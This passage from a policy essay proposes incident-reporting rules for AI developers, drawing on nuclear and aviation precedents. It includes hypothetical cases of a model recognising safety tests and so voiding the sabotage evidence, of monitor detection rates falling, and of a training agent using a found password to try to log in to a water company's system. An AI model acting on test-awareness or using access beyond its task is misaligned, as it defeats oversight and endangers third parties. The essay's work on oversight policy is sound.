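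**Tests that the model recognised.** Another developer will release a model only if it is 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than 1% of its tasks. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The developer runs 500 tests, sees no sabotage, and calculates a limit of 0.6%. After the release, a researcher finds that the model had recognised 300 of them as tests from the name of a fictional company. The other 200 give a limit of 1.5%, which is too high to have justified the release.

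Nobody has seen the model sabotage anything, and it may be safe. But the developer no longer has the evidence it relied on, so it must notify the regulator within 72 hours. The regulator could then ask the developer to restrict the model's access to sensitive systems until it has run better tests. The state AI laws would not require an incident report.

**A gradual fall in monitorability.** A monitor detects 92% of misbehaviour in one model, and the developer registers a minimum detection rate of 85%. In the next three models, the rate is 90%, 87% and 83%. Each drop is small, but the third takes the rate below the minimum. The loss will last more than 72 hours, so the developer must report it even if a listed substitute works.

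The minimum has to stay fixed while the models change. Nuclear regulation has a precedent in 10 CFR 50.46(a)(3), under which successive changes and errors in a cooling model count as significant once the resulting shifts in calculated temperature add up to more than 50°F. An AI developer that wants to replace a test should run the old and new versions on the same model so that the regulator can compare the results.

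If the test contains 400 examples of misbehaviour, chance alone typically moves a rate of 85% by about 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate may still be above the minimum. The draft requires a notice anyway, and the developer can explain the uncertainty and test more examples. If a notice were required only after statistical proof, developers would have an incentive to run small tests.

**An unauthorised action stopped by luck.** During training, an agent assigned to fix a software library finds a password in a public file and tries to log in to a water company's maintenance system. The login fails only because the company changed the password that morning. The developer must notify the regulator and the water company within 24 hours of discovering the attempt, and does not have to decide whether the agent would have damaged anything.

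The same clause would cover Anthropic's visa applications, which involved a real government website but no obvious attack or deception. A trigger based on evading oversight might miss them. Twenty applications with the same cause should go into one report that gives the total, although Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unresolved problem in this field.

### Five objections

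**The rule would punish developers that look for problems.** A developer that checks its old test results will find more errors than one that does not. By being candid with investigators, OpenAI gave California a number to use against it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's attorney general has also announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. As Wei and Heim point out, companies that fear litigation may keep fewer records.

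The draft reduces this problem in two ways. A developer that skips a registered test must report the test as lost, so it cannot avoid reporting by not testing, and a timely report cannot be the basis of a fine. The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further and bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer, except to prevent a risk. This bar is too broad, because a regulator may need to change a rule after learning that the rule does not work.

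Neither measure reveals an error that nobody was required to look for, but outsiders can help find such errors. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that members of the public will be able to report suspected incidents to New York's new AI office. A regulator should also avoid ranking developers by their number of reports.

**AI has no standard list of required safety-assessment capabilities.** A nuclear plant must by law be able to assess an emergency, so it is clear what the plant has lost when its instruments fail. For AI, the draft uses the developer's own safety case as the baseline, much as an offshore operator identifies its critical equipment before a platform starts work.

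Developers would then have a reason to register little and set low minimums. The regulator can add items, but only if it employs people who can recognise a weak list. A sensible first list would have a few items that developers already use, such as tests for cyber and biological capabilities and the monitors on agents with internet access. It would certainly need revision.

**A regulator could handle the volume of reports.** Suppose that ten developers each report 80 unauthorised actions a year, roughly the number OpenAI gave California, and 40 lost monitors or invalid results. The regulator would receive 1,200 reports a year, or about five each working day. If each report took two days to assess, 11 analysts could handle them. If each took a developer 100 hours at $129 an hour, the figures NRC staff assumed for nuclear notifications, reporting would cost the industry about $15.5 million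 a year.

Companies have to screen events that turn out not to be reportable, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is too optimistic in arguing that reporting burdens them only when an adverse event occurs. The number of reports could grow quickly as AI agents do more work on other people's systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) recommends filters that pick out informative reports and prevent floods of spurious ones. The regulator could also accept quarterly summaries of well-understood problems, as the FDA does for medical devices, if it publishes the totals.

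**Disclosure would expose weaknesses.** A notice that a monitor is down could help an attacker, and a regulator's archive of such notices would be a valuable target. This objection is stronger for AI than for nuclear plants, where an outsider can do little with knowing that half the sirens have failed.

A first notice can be useful without technical detail. The developer can name the affected monitor and give the length of the outage, while keeping the logs for inspectors to read on site. The regulator could then publish yearly totals for each developer after the problems have been fixed. Keeping the reports secret permanently would be a mistake, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator was acting on them.

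**The regulator might be unable to act on what it learns.** The FAA's inaction near Reagan airport makes this the most serious objection. Wei and Heim say regulators may even prefer not to receive reports that reflect badly on them. The draft would require the regulator to answer each full report and let it order temporary safeguards, such as cutting off an agent's internet access while its monitor is down.

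Using those powers would require staff and outside help. GovAI wants independent investigations, and CSET recommends a separate investigative agency. The EU's rules do not require independent investigations even after a serious incident. Ortega's proposal would let the government examine the AI system involved and require every relevant developer to fix the weakness it found.

A legislature that will not pay for any of this should pass a smaller rule. Reports of unauthorised actions would still be useful, because the owner of the affected system can act on them even if the regulator does not. Reports of lost monitors and invalid tests are useful mainly to someone with the expertise to question the developer's response. Without that person, they would add little beyond a record to consult after an accident.
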